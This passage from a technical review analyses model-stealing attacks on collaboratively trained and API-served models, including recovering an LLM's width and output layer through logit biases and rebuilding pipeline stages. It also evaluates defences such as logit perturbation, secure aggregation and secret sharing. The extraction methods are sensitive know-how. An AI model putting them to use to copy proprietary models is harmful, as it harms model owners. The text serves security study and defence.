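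The copy learned more slowly from changing gradients than from constant ones, but ended up better. Li and colleagues think the changes make the generated images more varied, and that the easy early images help the copy to learn. PCAT showed a similar benefit from the server's side, where a copy trained alongside the victim beat one trained afterwards. Gradient matching may fail in a setting where EMGAN works because an old gradient is wrong for the server part's new weights, while a generated image can still be a usable example of a dog.

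EMGAN using only generated images also worked when each client had data from only two classes. The copy scored 65.47% and the victim 63.25%. With 50 real images from the attacker's own two classes, the copy scored 19.49%, about what would be expected from a copy that predicts only two of the ten classes.

The copies did worse when there were more classes or when the server held more layers. Li and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet deployed split federated learning, so these experiments show a possible risk rather than attacks that have happened.

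### The cut layer sets two interests against each other

A company that wants to protect its server part could keep more layers, but the clients would then hold fewer, and their activations would reveal more about their private images. In the 2023 tests by Li and colleagues, the mean squared error of images reconstructed from the activations fell from 0.0217 with four server layers to 0.0114 with five, so the reconstructions were more accurate. A deeper client part also made PCAT's copies worse, which gives clients a second reason to want more of the layers.

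In the EMGAN tests, the owner is assumed to put data protection first and so picks the smallest client part that keeps the reconstruction error above 0.025. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, that leaves six layers with the client and five with the server. Better ways of hiding images in the activations would let the owner move layers back to the server, which would also make copying harder.

Li and colleagues also tried weakening the client part with L1 regularisation, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights to the training loss. This pushes the weights towards zero and limits the features that the client part can extract, so an attacker has less to build on. The table shows the effect on Train with 1,000 images and five server layers.

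| Strength λ | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.71 | 90.23 | 94.73 | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43 | 87.45 | 91.10 | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37 | 82.18 | 86.01 | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00 | 76.45 | 80.78 | 0.0145 |

The mildest setting seems the most attractive. The victim lost 1.3 points and the copy lost 2.8, and the reconstruction error more than doubled, so the setting also protected the clients' images. Under the strongest setting, the copy lost 13.8 points, but nearly half of that loss came from making the victim worse. With four server layers, the victim lost 8.5 points under the strongest setting, and the copy was only 2.4 points behind it. The defence widens the gap between the copy and the original, but it also makes the model worse for every honest user.

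In *EMGAN*, Li and colleagues criticise this loss of accuracy and propose that the server return gradients only to clients whose training loss is high enough. The attacker's generated images have unusually low loss, so the attacker mostly receives no gradients. The rule cut the data-free copy to 38%, but the copy made with some real images still reached 75%. That is close to the 71.71% that Train reached with 50 images and no gradients, an attack that restricting gradients cannot prevent. The rule also stops working when honest clients have little data, because their losses are then similar to the attacker's.

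### Model completion in vertical federated learning

The idea behind Train appeared a year earlier in vertical federated learning. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, showed how a passive party, which has no labels, can complete its own local model and do without the active party:

1. It takes part in the joint training as agreed, which leaves it with a trained local model.
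2. It adds a few new layers with random weights on top.
3. It trains the result on a handful of labelled records and its many unlabelled ones.

Fu and colleagues were mainly concerned with the theft of labels, such as who has a disease. But the attacker also gains a model that predicts labels for any record whose features it holds, including new records. This model serves the same purpose as the joint model, but it uses only the attacker's features, and its layers need not resemble the active party's.

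The next table compares the completed model with the joint model when two parties each hold half of the features. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for the breast tissue images, where they are F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) times 100.

| Data | Labels the attacker has | Joint model | Completed, training records | Completed, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40 | 82.80 | 80.24 | 62.99 |
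| CINIC-10 photographs | 40 | 73.69 | 72.06 | 54.40 |
| Yahoo questions and answers | 100 | 71.67 | 63.35 | 63.70 |
| Criteo advertising clicks | 100 | 71.32 | 68.28 | 67.85 |
| Breast tissue images | 70 | 83.40 | 76.14 | 75.19 |

The last column matters for judging a copy. On CIFAR-10, the completed model recovered the labels of training photographs almost as accurately as the joint model classifies new ones, but it was 17 points worse on photographs it had not seen. The gradients had trained the local model to fit the labels of the training photographs, so it had probably memorised something about them. The attacker also saw only the left half of each picture, which limits what any copy could do alone.

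Fu and colleagues ran the right kind of control on CIFAR-10, repeating the last step with an untrained local model and the same 40 labels. Accuracy on new photographs fell from 62.99% to 16.83%. With ten labels, it fell from 52.35% to 11.38%. Joint training clearly helped the passive party, but the size of the benefit is less certain because Fu and colleagues used a version of MixMatch without its usual image alterations. Their untrained control reached only 32.18% with 320 labels, far below what Jagielski and colleagues' copy achieved with fewer labels on whole images. A more capable attacker might do much better without joint training than this control suggests.

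A malicious party can also make the joint model rely more on its local model. In Fu and colleagues' active version, the attacker enlarges its training steps as long as they keep pointing in the same direction. Its local model then improves faster than the others, and the top layers come to depend on it. This raised the attacker's accuracy on new records from 54.40% to 59.95% on CINIC-10, but only from 62.99% to 63.42% on CIFAR-10. The joint model's performance barely changed, so the active party would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

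The attack's success depends on how much the passive party contributes. The passive version hardly worked when that party had an eighth of the Criteo features. On the breast tissue images, the active version's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.64 with ten. It rose to 0.76 when the attacker secretly added features that other parties also supplied.

If the active party only adds up the partial outputs, the attacker doesn't need to find labels elsewhere. The gradient for the correct class is then its predicted probability minus 1, and the gradient for any other class is its predicted probability. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, and Fu and colleagues used this to recover every training label. With these labels, the attacker can train its own predictor.

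### How far model completion reaches

Two papers from 2026 give differing evidence on how general this threat is. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that local models mostly extract features, while the active party's layers connect those features to labels. On this view, model completion succeeds on ordinary image datasets because pictures of the same class already resemble each other. When they assigned new tasks that broke the match between features and labels, the attacks' accuracy fell sharply, and in some cases they failed completely.

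Their measurements support a division of labour between the local layers and the active party's layers. Across five datasets, the highest estimated mutual information between a layer's output and the labels (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) was 13 to 307 times higher in the active party's layers than in the local ones. The accompanying theorem, that this information grows with depth, is harder to accept, because each layer computes its output from the previous one and cannot add information about the true labels. The proof assumes that the label depends on the data only through the network's final output, which holds for the network's predictions but not for the true labels. The estimates more likely show how easily one can predict the labels from each layer's output.

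That reading still matters in practice, and it agrees with the split learning results. Liu and colleagues found that giving the active party one more layer substantially weakened the attacks, and giving it three more made them no better than guessing. As in split learning, the party left with fewer layers may then reveal more about its features.

*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labelled records. The attacker sorts its own records into as many clusters as there are classes and tries every way of matching classes to clusters. It trains a simulated model for one round under each matching and keeps the model whose gradients best match those from the first round of the real training. Ten classes give 3,628,800 possible matchings, but a shortcut that compares classes in pairs cuts the number to try, which then grows with the cube of the number of classes. The attacker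 then finishes training the chosen model and can make predictions without the active party.

The attacker copies none of the finished model's knowledge, because the comparison uses only the first round, when the joint model has learned almost nothing. It learns only which label belongs to which cluster, about 22 bits of information for ten classes. The method also relies on the clusters matching the labels, the same match that Liu and colleagues identified as the weak point of model completion. Jiang and colleagues cite a clustering method that sorts CIFAR-10 with 79% accuracy, but a bank's customers are unlikely to separate as clearly into those who will repay a loan and those who won't.

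## Large language models trained or served by many parties

Most classifiers in the attacks so far chose among 10 to 200 classes. A language model chooses the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and gives each token a logit. With that many logits per answer, a recipient can calculate part of the model directly instead of training a copy to imitate it.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how this works. A language model turns its input into a hidden state g, which is a list of h numbers, and its output layer multiplies g by a matrix W with one row per token:

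z = W g

The number h is the model's width. The smallest LLaMA model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so each answer contains 32,000 logits that depend on only 4,096 numbers. If the columns of Q hold the logits for many prompts and the columns of H hold the corresponding hidden states, then Q = WH, so the rank of Q (the number of linearly independent columns) cannot exceed h.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and returns these logits for three prompts.

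| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is the second minus the first, so the rank is 2, and further prompts would not raise it. The recipient now knows the width. It also knows that C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and that D's is always B's subtracted from twice A's. These rules come from W, whose rows in this example are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

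The recipient can recover the output layer W only up to a linear change of basis. The first two columns equal WG, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix containing the two unknown hidden states. A model with output layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹g would return exactly the same logits, so the recipient cannot distinguish it from the original, however many answers it collects.

With real models, rounding errors stop any column from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues instead looked for a sharp drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. They needed slightly more than 2,048 answers to find the width of a 2,048-wide model. For five of six open models, their estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

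The method works only if the vocabulary is larger than the model's hidden width. A CIFAR-10 classifier returns ten logits, so the rank of its outputs cannot exceed ten, and the method cannot recover the width of its much wider hidden layer. The experiments on small image classifiers therefore do not reveal this weakness.

### Commercial models, and what their providers changed

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all its logits. OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used a large bias B to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that was normally likeliest. If y is a returned log-probability, then

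zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this over the vocabulary gives every logit relative to R's. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
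| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also proved that sending probabilities instead of logits doesn't hide the structure, because the logits a recipient can work out from them also vary in at most h directions.

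The output layer is a small part of a language model. In the smallest LLaMA model, it has about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer and no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers below.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, reports that after one change, a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns only the top 20 log-probabilities, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any.

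Hiding the scores doesn't protect the output layer if users can still set token biases. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and the bias needed reveals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit.

In exact arithmetic, an attacker can learn only these gaps, because adding the same constant to every logit never changes the chosen token. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding reveals the constant too. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2⁻¹⁹ apart between 16 and 32, and twice as far apart just above 32. Adding a carefully chosen pair of biases to logits of 30 and 28 therefore rounds differently from adding it to logits of 29.875 and 27.875, although both pairs of logits give identical probabilities. If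 the logits stay stable between queries and lie in a known range, 52 queries recover two of them exactly. Chen and Gong used the method to extract the whole output layer of a small model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, from its token choices alone, again only up to a change of basis.

### Groups that exchange full logits

In federated distillation with language models, the protocol would already supply the logits, so a member would not need biases or thousands of paid queries to get them. A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, so a single round on one public document could be enough to reveal the model's width and output layer. For a model with a width of 4,096, the document would need about 4,100 tokens, or some 3,000 words.

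Once the recipient knows WG, it can also recover the last hidden layer's activations from each set of logits, up to the same change of basis. Sending full logits is therefore close to sending those activations. A student could train to reproduce both the activations and the logits, although none of these studies measured how much that would improve a copy.

Averaging the clients' logits gives some protection. If each of K clients has a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the rank of the averaged logits can be as high as 4,096K. With eight or more different models, this limit exceeds the vocabulary size, and an attacker may learn nothing from the rank. With fewer, the rank can reveal the models' combined width, but the average still mixes their output layers together. Averaging does not protect clients from a server that receives each client's logits separately, or from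 each other in a group of two.

Sending only the top 20 logits at each position also blocks this calculation if the recipient can't add biases, because each new position adds 4,096 unknowns in the hidden state but only 20 equations. The top 20 can still reveal smaller facts. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format that OpenAI's models used for their logits from a single answer. A student model can also train on the top 20, so truncation protects the output layer better than the model's behaviour.

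Groups that run their own models must set these limits themselves. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, can return any number of logits. The exposure also depends on where a model came from. Companies that fine-tune the same public model, as in split fine-tuning, already have its original output layer, so the attack could reveal only what a partner has changed.

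### Layers below the output

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers an explanation of why the attack stops at the output layer. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix of the layer below could change without altering any output, because the network's inputs never exercised them. No attack could recover such weights from outputs, but an attacker who wants a working copy doesn't need them as long as the inputs stay the same. The example is tiny, so it is weak evidence of what proportion of a real model's weights is hidden in this way.

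An attacker who can reach an inner layer directly can learn more. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied an attacker who can send any input to a single feed-forward block and see its raw output. They say that this could happen when several machines share the work of running a model. A feed-forward block has a layer of hidden neurons, each with a list of input weights wⱼ. The attack measures how the block's output curves as the input changes. For any one output, this curvature has the form

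Σⱼ cⱼ wⱼ wⱼᵀ

where the numbers cⱼ differ between outputs but the weights wⱼ do not. By comparing 16 such measurements, Hasan and Vassilev could work out the directions of the weights.

On small image classifiers, the recovered directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94 with the true ones, depending on the type of neuron. The researchers then fitted the block's remaining parameters and replaced the original block with the copy. The resulting network agreed with the original on more than 92% of images, though the two networks were identical in every other layer.

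The measurements took 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the number of inputs to the block. That was 8,193 queries for these classifiers, but a block with 4,096 inputs would need about 34 million. In a network that passes activations from one participant to the next, an attacker would also need to control the block's inputs and see its outputs, which usually means holding the layers on both sides.

### Collecting a model one stage at a time

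A participant in such a network has a simpler way to get the weights, which is to collect them piece by piece over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers people who pool their computers over the internet to train and run a model too large for any one of them. Each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and several replicas of each stage run in parallel. An attacker can join, save its stage, leave, and rejoin under a new identity in the hope of getting a different stage.

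The researchers work at Pluralis Research, which has a commercial interest in preventing this. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that contributors own a share of the model and earn money when others pay to use it. If one contributor could take the whole model and run it more cheaply in a data centre, those shares would lose their value.

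Let p be the attacker's share of all the machines, R the number of replicas, S the number of stages and T the number of time steps. If the network assigns machines at random at each step, the chance of collecting every stage is

[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S ≈ (pRT)^S

Suppose an attacker controls a thousandth of the machines (p = 0.001), with R = 10 and S = 8. The exact formula gives the attacker a 2.6% chance of having the whole model after 100 steps and a 50% chance after about 250, which is a short time. The approximation is accurate only for small probabilities, and it already reaches 1 after 100 steps here.

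Long and colleagues address this by repeatedly changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix V and the next begins by multiplying them by U. The two participants pick a random invertible matrix T, replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and then delete T. The product is still VU, so the model's answers stay the same.

Suppose V and U are single numbers instead of matrices, with V = 2 and U = 3, so their product is 6. A first transform of 5 multiplies V by 5 and divides U by 5, giving 10 and 0.6. A second transform of 0.5 then gives 5 and 1.2. The product is still 6 after each transform. An attacker who saved V after the first transform and U after the second would get 10 × 1.2 = 12, twice the correct product. In a real model, this mismatch scrambles thousands of activations.

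To repair the join, the attacker needs the product of all the transforms made between the two dates. A participant knows only those made while it was there, so it can connect stages from adjacent steps but not from distant ones. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, connections that skip over layers tie each stage to the transforms on both sides. The attacker must then collect all the stages within three consecutive steps, and the chance of doing so is approximately

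(T − 2)(3pR)^S

With the same values, (0.03)⁸ is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, so the chance over a million steps is about 0.7 in a million. With a transform every 30 seconds, a million steps would take almost a year.

This protection depends heavily on the attacker's share of the machines. By the exact version of the formula, an attacker with 1% of the machines instead of 0.1% has an even chance of success after about 33,000 steps, or 11 days. Long and colleagues write that the chance stays small even over very long periods if 3pR is below about 0.2. With only eight stages, however, a value of 0.2 would make success likely within a million steps. More stages make success much less likely, and the researchers expect between 10 and 100.

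Skip connections matter just as much, because without them the attacker needs only to collect both stages of each neighbouring pair within three steps of each other, and can collect different pairs at different times. With p = 0.001 and eight stages, the attacker would almost certainly succeed within 10,000 steps, or three and a half days. All these formulas assume that participants are randomly assigned to stages at every step. The proposed network would keep participants in the same stage and make newcomers wait, which should improve its odds of resisting the attack.

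In simulations on single machines, the transforms added about 3% to the time needed to produce answers and 10% to memory use. After 10,000 transforms, two small language models performed as well as before, as long as the network kept a high-precision copy of the weights.

### Repairing the stages

An attacker with stages from different dates could also try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues measure the security of the network by the ratio

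cost of the copy / cost of training the model from scratch

where the copy must perform about as well as the original. They count both the computing power that the attacker contributes while collecting stages and whatever it spends afterwards. A ratio near 0 means that copying is almost free, and the researchers think that anything above 0.1 would probably put a large model out of an individual attacker's reach.

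They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, by breaking every boundary between layers. The broken model performed as badly as one with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to a perplexity of 20 on a collection of web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80%.

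The 60% figure applies to a model with a break between every pair of layers. An eight-stage network has only seven boundaries, and it would have fewer breaks than that if an attacker obtained neighbouring stages from the same date, as might happen. Long and colleagues found that the gentler settings used for fine-tuning worked best on models with only a few breaks. They don't report the resources needed to repair such models, but it could well take fewer.

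An attacker may also be able to calculate the missing transforms. If the same input passes through the network on two dates, the activations at a boundary differ only by the transforms made in between, and an attacker with enough activations from both dates can solve for them. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same input is very unlikely to come up twice. That seems right for training on a huge dataset, but after training, a participant could also be a customer and submit the same text on both dates. Random routing among replicas would make both copies less likely to reach the attacker's machines. Long and colleagues do not analyse this case.

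### Training a student on the answers

Long and colleagues list several ways to obtain an equivalent model, including training one from scratch, stealing all the weights, and repairing or completing a partial set. They do not include training a student model only on the network's answers. They mention earlier attacks of this kind but set them aside as a threat from outside users, while they focus on participants.

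The transforms can't prevent such an attack, because they are designed to leave the answers unchanged. If a student reached the same performance for 5% of the original cost, the ratio would be 0.05, however often the network changed its weights. It is unknown whether a student could do this. Hinton and colleagues' speech recogniser came close to full accuracy when trained with soft targets on 3% of the data, but it was a much smaller model with a narrower task.

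Some participants would also be better placed than a customer to copy the model. In ordinary pipeline training, the participant holding the last stage calculates the error, so it has the model's full logits and the correct next tokens, which amount to the training text. It could save this text with complete soft targets, although the targets would come from an unfinished model until training was nearly over.

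Companies that serve language models report that others already train students on their answers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, which proposes a way of sampling answers that makes them less useful to a student, Anthropic has described large-scale distillation campaigns against its models. The campaigns focused on a few valuable abilities, including reasoning, tool use and coding. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns models that one company trained and served, not joint training. The scale of a campaign also doesn't show how good the resulting students were.

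Since Anthropic does not return log-probabilities, the campaigns presumably collected text. Withholding logits would then have protected the output layer without removing the incentive to distil. The focus on a few abilities also makes economic sense, because copying one skill takes far less data than copying everything a model can do.

Long and colleagues' cost ratio could miss this kind of loss, because it counts only copies that match the original's overall performance. A student that writes code as well as the network but does little else would not count as a copy, yet it could take much of the network's income if most customers pay for coding. A group that wants to know how exposed it is should therefore also measure the cost of copying the abilities its customers pay for.

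## Defences and what they cost

A prediction service can defend against copying by giving answers that are useful to customers but hard to train a model on. This is harder to do in federated distillation, because the honest clients also train on the predictions they receive. Making those predictions harder to learn from hurts the clients as well as the attacker, so a defence is worth having only if it reduces the accuracy of the attacker's copy more than that of the clients' models.

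### FedLP: noise on a single logit

Wan and colleagues developed both AdaMSA, an attack in which a server copies a client's model from its logits, and a defence called Federated Logit Perturbation (FedLP). In FedLP, the client alters its logits before sending them. The altered logits p′ should mislead the server's training as much as possible while staying close to the true logits p.

The client cannot see the server's copy and may not know whether one exists. It uses its own model from the previous round as a stand-in, since a good copy would resemble that model. Let θ be the stand-in's parameters, and let G(θ, p) be the gradient of its cross-entropy loss when it trains towards p. The client then wants to solve

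max over p′ of ‖G(θ, p′) − G(θ, p)‖₂, subject to ‖p′ − p‖₁ ≤ γ

The first expression is the length of the change in the gradient. The second is the sum of the absolute changes to the logits, and γ is the largest sum the client allows.

Solving this for every public input would take more computation than most client devices can afford. FedLP therefore takes a shortcut in each round:

1. The client draws one random number Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
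2. It adds Z to the first class's logit for every public input and measures the total change in the gradients.
3. It repeats this for each of the other classes.
4. It picks the class with the largest total change and sends its logits with Z added to that class.

σ sets the typical size of the change, but γ is no longer a strict cap because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Suppose Z is 1 and the chosen class is "truck". For the earlier car photograph, the network would send logits of 4, 3 and 0 instead of 4, 2 and 0. The probability of "truck" would rise from 12% to 27%, but "car" would still have the highest probability.

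Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can distort the probabilities that other clients learn from:

KL(softmax(p)‖softmax(p′)) ≤ ¼ ‖p − p′‖₂²

The average of Z² is σ², so the expected distortion is at most σ²/4, whichever class the client picks. In the truck example, the limit is 0.25 and the actual divergence is 0.07. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not guarantee the accuracy of the final model. The bound also applies to the attacker, whose copy trains on the same altered logits, so a σ small enough to leave the collaboration almost undisturbed also gives the copy almost correct targets.

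A second theorem shows that FedLP changes the stand-in's gradient by at least as much as Gaussian noise spread over all the classes, if both have the same expected total size and the noise is small. Matching them by total size favours FedLP, because with ten classes the spread-out noise has only a tenth of FedLP's expected squared size, and the bound on distortion depends on the squared size. The theorem therefore doesn't show that FedLP disrupts the gradient more for the same harm to the other clients.

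### What FedLP cost in tests

Wan and colleagues compared FedLP with Gaussian and Laplace noise added to the logits. In the handwriting test (EMNIST), when each defence held the copy to about 70% accuracy, FedLP lowered the client's accuracy by around 8 percentage points less than either kind of noise did. In the two house-number tests (SVHN), holding the copy to about 61% lowered the client's accuracy by 12.11 and 11.88 points.

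The client's accuracy without any defence was 71.11%, so a loss of 12.11 points leaves 59.0%, slightly worse than the copy. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, for this defence and the others that Wan and colleagues tried in the first of the two house-number settings.

| Measure | Client's model | Copy (AdaMSA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.11 | 71.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.89 | 65.61 |
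| Laplace noise | 65.22 | 67.64 |
| Single exchange | 63.41 | 62.49 |
| FedLP, with the copy at about 61% | 59.0 | 61 |
| Unrelated public images | 53.57 | 53.78 |

In every reported result, the copy was at most 2.5 points less accurate than the client's model, and sometimes more accurate. Each defence lowered the copy's accuracy mainly by making the client's model less accurate. Wan and colleagues measure leakage only by the copy's accuracy, which cannot distinguish a well-protected model from an inaccurate one. The gap in accuracy between the two models would have been more informative.

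Surprisingly, FedLP didn't do better here. If ten clients add independent noise, the squared noise in their average is about a tenth of that in one client's logits. The honest clients, who learn from the average, should therefore lose much less accuracy than a server that copies one of them, but the reported accuracies don't show this advantage. The noise scale is also puzzling. Wan and colleagues give it as 0.01 for the Gaussian and Laplace runs. Noise that small would hardly affect ordinary logits, yet the clients lost between 5 and 9 points of accuracy in these runs across the three settings.

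### Could a server remove the noise?

AdaMSA averages the victim's logits over four rounds, so it already removes some of FedLP's noise. If the client picks the same class each time, averaging four independent values of Z halves the typical error. A server could average over more rounds, but the logits from earlier rounds come from a less trained model.

A server that knows the client uses FedLP has a better option, because every public input in a round gets the same Z on the same class. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

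p′(x₁) − p′(x₂) = p(x₁) − p(x₂)

and the noise cancels exactly. If the true "truck" logits for two images are 2 and 6 and the client sends 3 and 7, the server still learns that the second image scores four higher. All it lacks is one number per round, a constant bias towards or against a single class. It could estimate that number from the jump in the class's average logit between rounds. Even a copy that kept the bias might need only a small correction, like the one that let Hinton and colleagues' student recognise a digit it had never seen.

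This weakness follows from the algorithm as Wan and colleagues describe it, but they tested FedLP only against AdaMSA, which has no step for identifying the noise. There seems to be no published test with an attacker who knows about the defence. Drawing a new Z for each input would prevent the exact cancellation, though averaging over rounds would still help the server. The noise would also tend to cancel out as the copy trained on many inputs.

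FedLP also has to try every class for each prediction. That takes only ten trials for digits, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need 32,000.

### Sending less

As a defence, a client can send only the top class of each prediction. This removes most of the information in the prediction, but the effect on a copy varies widely. In Atli and colleagues' tests, this defence ruined the copy of a bird classifier and barely affected the copy of a traffic-sign classifier.

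More recent attacks depend less on probabilities. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran two attacks that generate their own query images. On CIFAR-10, the attack that uses probabilities produced a copy with 87.36% accuracy from 20 million queries, and the attack that uses only labels produced one with 84.67% accuracy from 8 million. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack produced the more accurate copy, at 72.57% against 58.72%, with a twentieth of the queries. These results show that an owner cannot rely on hiding probabilities, but they don't isolate the value of probabilities to an attacker, because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

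Sharing only labels may still be a reasonable choice for a consortium, because the collaboration can work well without scores, as it did in the hERG trial. It also prevents a recipient who cannot add biases from calculating a language model's output layer.

Limiting the clients to a single exchange is harder to recommend. It lowered their accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the house-number tests and by 15 in the handwriting test, from 83.43% to 68.23%, and the copy still reached 67.18%. Neither a single exchange nor unrelated public images gave the client a clear advantage over its copy.

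### Hiding individual predictions in a sum

Secure aggregation removes the signal that AdaMSA needs. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every logit, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If two clients have logits of 3 and 5 and their secret number is 50, they send 53 and −45. The server adds these to get the correct total of 8 but cannot tell what either client predicted. Real systems send the remainder after dividing each masked value by a large number, so that the values look completely random.

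Secure aggregation is more promising than noise for federated distillation because it hides client k's predictions while giving honest clients the same average to learn from, apart from rounding. The server and every client can still train on that average.

The protection secure aggregation gives depends on the size and make-up of the group. If there are only two clients, each can subtract its own logits from the sum to recover the other's, and the server can do the same if it runs one of them. A client that misses a round may also expose itself, because the change in the sum roughly equals its missing contribution if the other models have changed little. A sum is also better at hiding which client knows something than at hiding what the group knows. If only one hospital has seen a rare disease, most of what the sum reveals about that disease comes from that hospital.

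The server also can no longer inspect each client's predictions, so it is harder to catch a client that sends misleading ones. It can still compute a weighted average if each client multiplies its predictions by its own weight before masking them. A broker such as Lhasa could probably work this way, since the weights depend on data that each company already holds. Wan and colleagues did not test AdaMSA against secure aggregation, so it is unclear how well an attacker could copy one client's model from the average.

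### Differential privacy protects records, not the model

Some designers add noise to predictions for a different reason. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect what a client releases. A randomised procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

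Differential privacy gives patients a guarantee but does not protect the hospital's investment in the model. It limits how much any single record can affect the model, whereas a copy mostly needs the patterns that thousands of records share. A hospital could train a model with differential privacy and then publish all its parameters. The guarantee would still hold, because no later use of the published model can weaken it, but anyone could copy the model directly.

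Adding noise does not by itself provide a formal privacy guarantee. The client must also limit how much one record can change its logits and account for every round, because each release weakens the protection. Wan and colleagues call their Gaussian and Laplace baselines differential privacy but give no value of ε. They do not claim differential privacy for FedLP, and the noise it adds could not provide that guarantee because the differences between inputs reach the server unaltered.

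A hospital that fears tests of membership still has good reason to want differential privacy. It needs something else to protect the model.

### Split learning: masking activations and checking gradients

A split-learning client can hide its activations from the server. *Split Happens* does this with function secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a function f between two servers so that neither can read it. The client adds a random mask α to its activations h and sends h + α to both servers. Each server applies its share of f, and the two results add up to f(h) because the client prepared the shares to cancel the mask. The client then runs the last layer itself, so neither server sees the predictions or the labels.

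The table compares results with and without this defence for a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained for ten epochs on a desktop computer. The unprotected version is ordinary U-shaped split learning.

| Data | Minutes, unprotected | Minutes, protected | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.44 | 171 | 99.30 | 97.21 |
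| Fashion-MNIST | 1.53 | 362 | 89.65 | 79.23 |
| CIFAR | 1.20 | 570 | 65.79 | 45.78 |

*Split Happens* took 475 times as long to train on the CIFAR photographs and lost 20 points of accuracy. It roughly doubled the network traffic on MNIST and nearly quadrupled it on CIFAR. AriaNN, an older method that puts the whole network under function secret sharing, kept 65.57% accuracy on the same photographs but took 2,234 minutes, or about 37 hours. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from the way *Split Happens* combines secret sharing with split learning.

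*Split Happens* argues that the masks defeat PCAT and FORA, two attacks in which a server copies the client's part, but does not test the claim. Its main reason is that the server never sees real activations, but the simpler version of PCAT does not need them because it works from the finished server part. Function secret sharing prevents this attack only as long as neither server can read the server part. The attack would become possible again if the two servers pooled their shares, or if the company that supplied the computing power received the finished server part as its reward.

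*Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review by two of the same researchers, calls split learning based on this method "far from practical implementation". It also describes systems in which the client encrypts its activations and the server computes on the encrypted values. Two of these systems leave the server with only one fully connected layer, so they do little to reduce the computation on a client's weak device.

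Checking the server's gradients takes far fewer resources, and can reveal the feature-space hijacking attack, which ignores the labels. But according to *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a later attack called SplitSpy runs a legitimate model alongside the hijacking, so the server can return normal-looking gradients when the client tests it. The review also reports that adding noise to the activations did not stop hijacking by itself. A more basic problem for a client worried about copying is that no gradient check can reveal PCAT, because it returns correct gradients.

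### Ensembles that are hard to imitate

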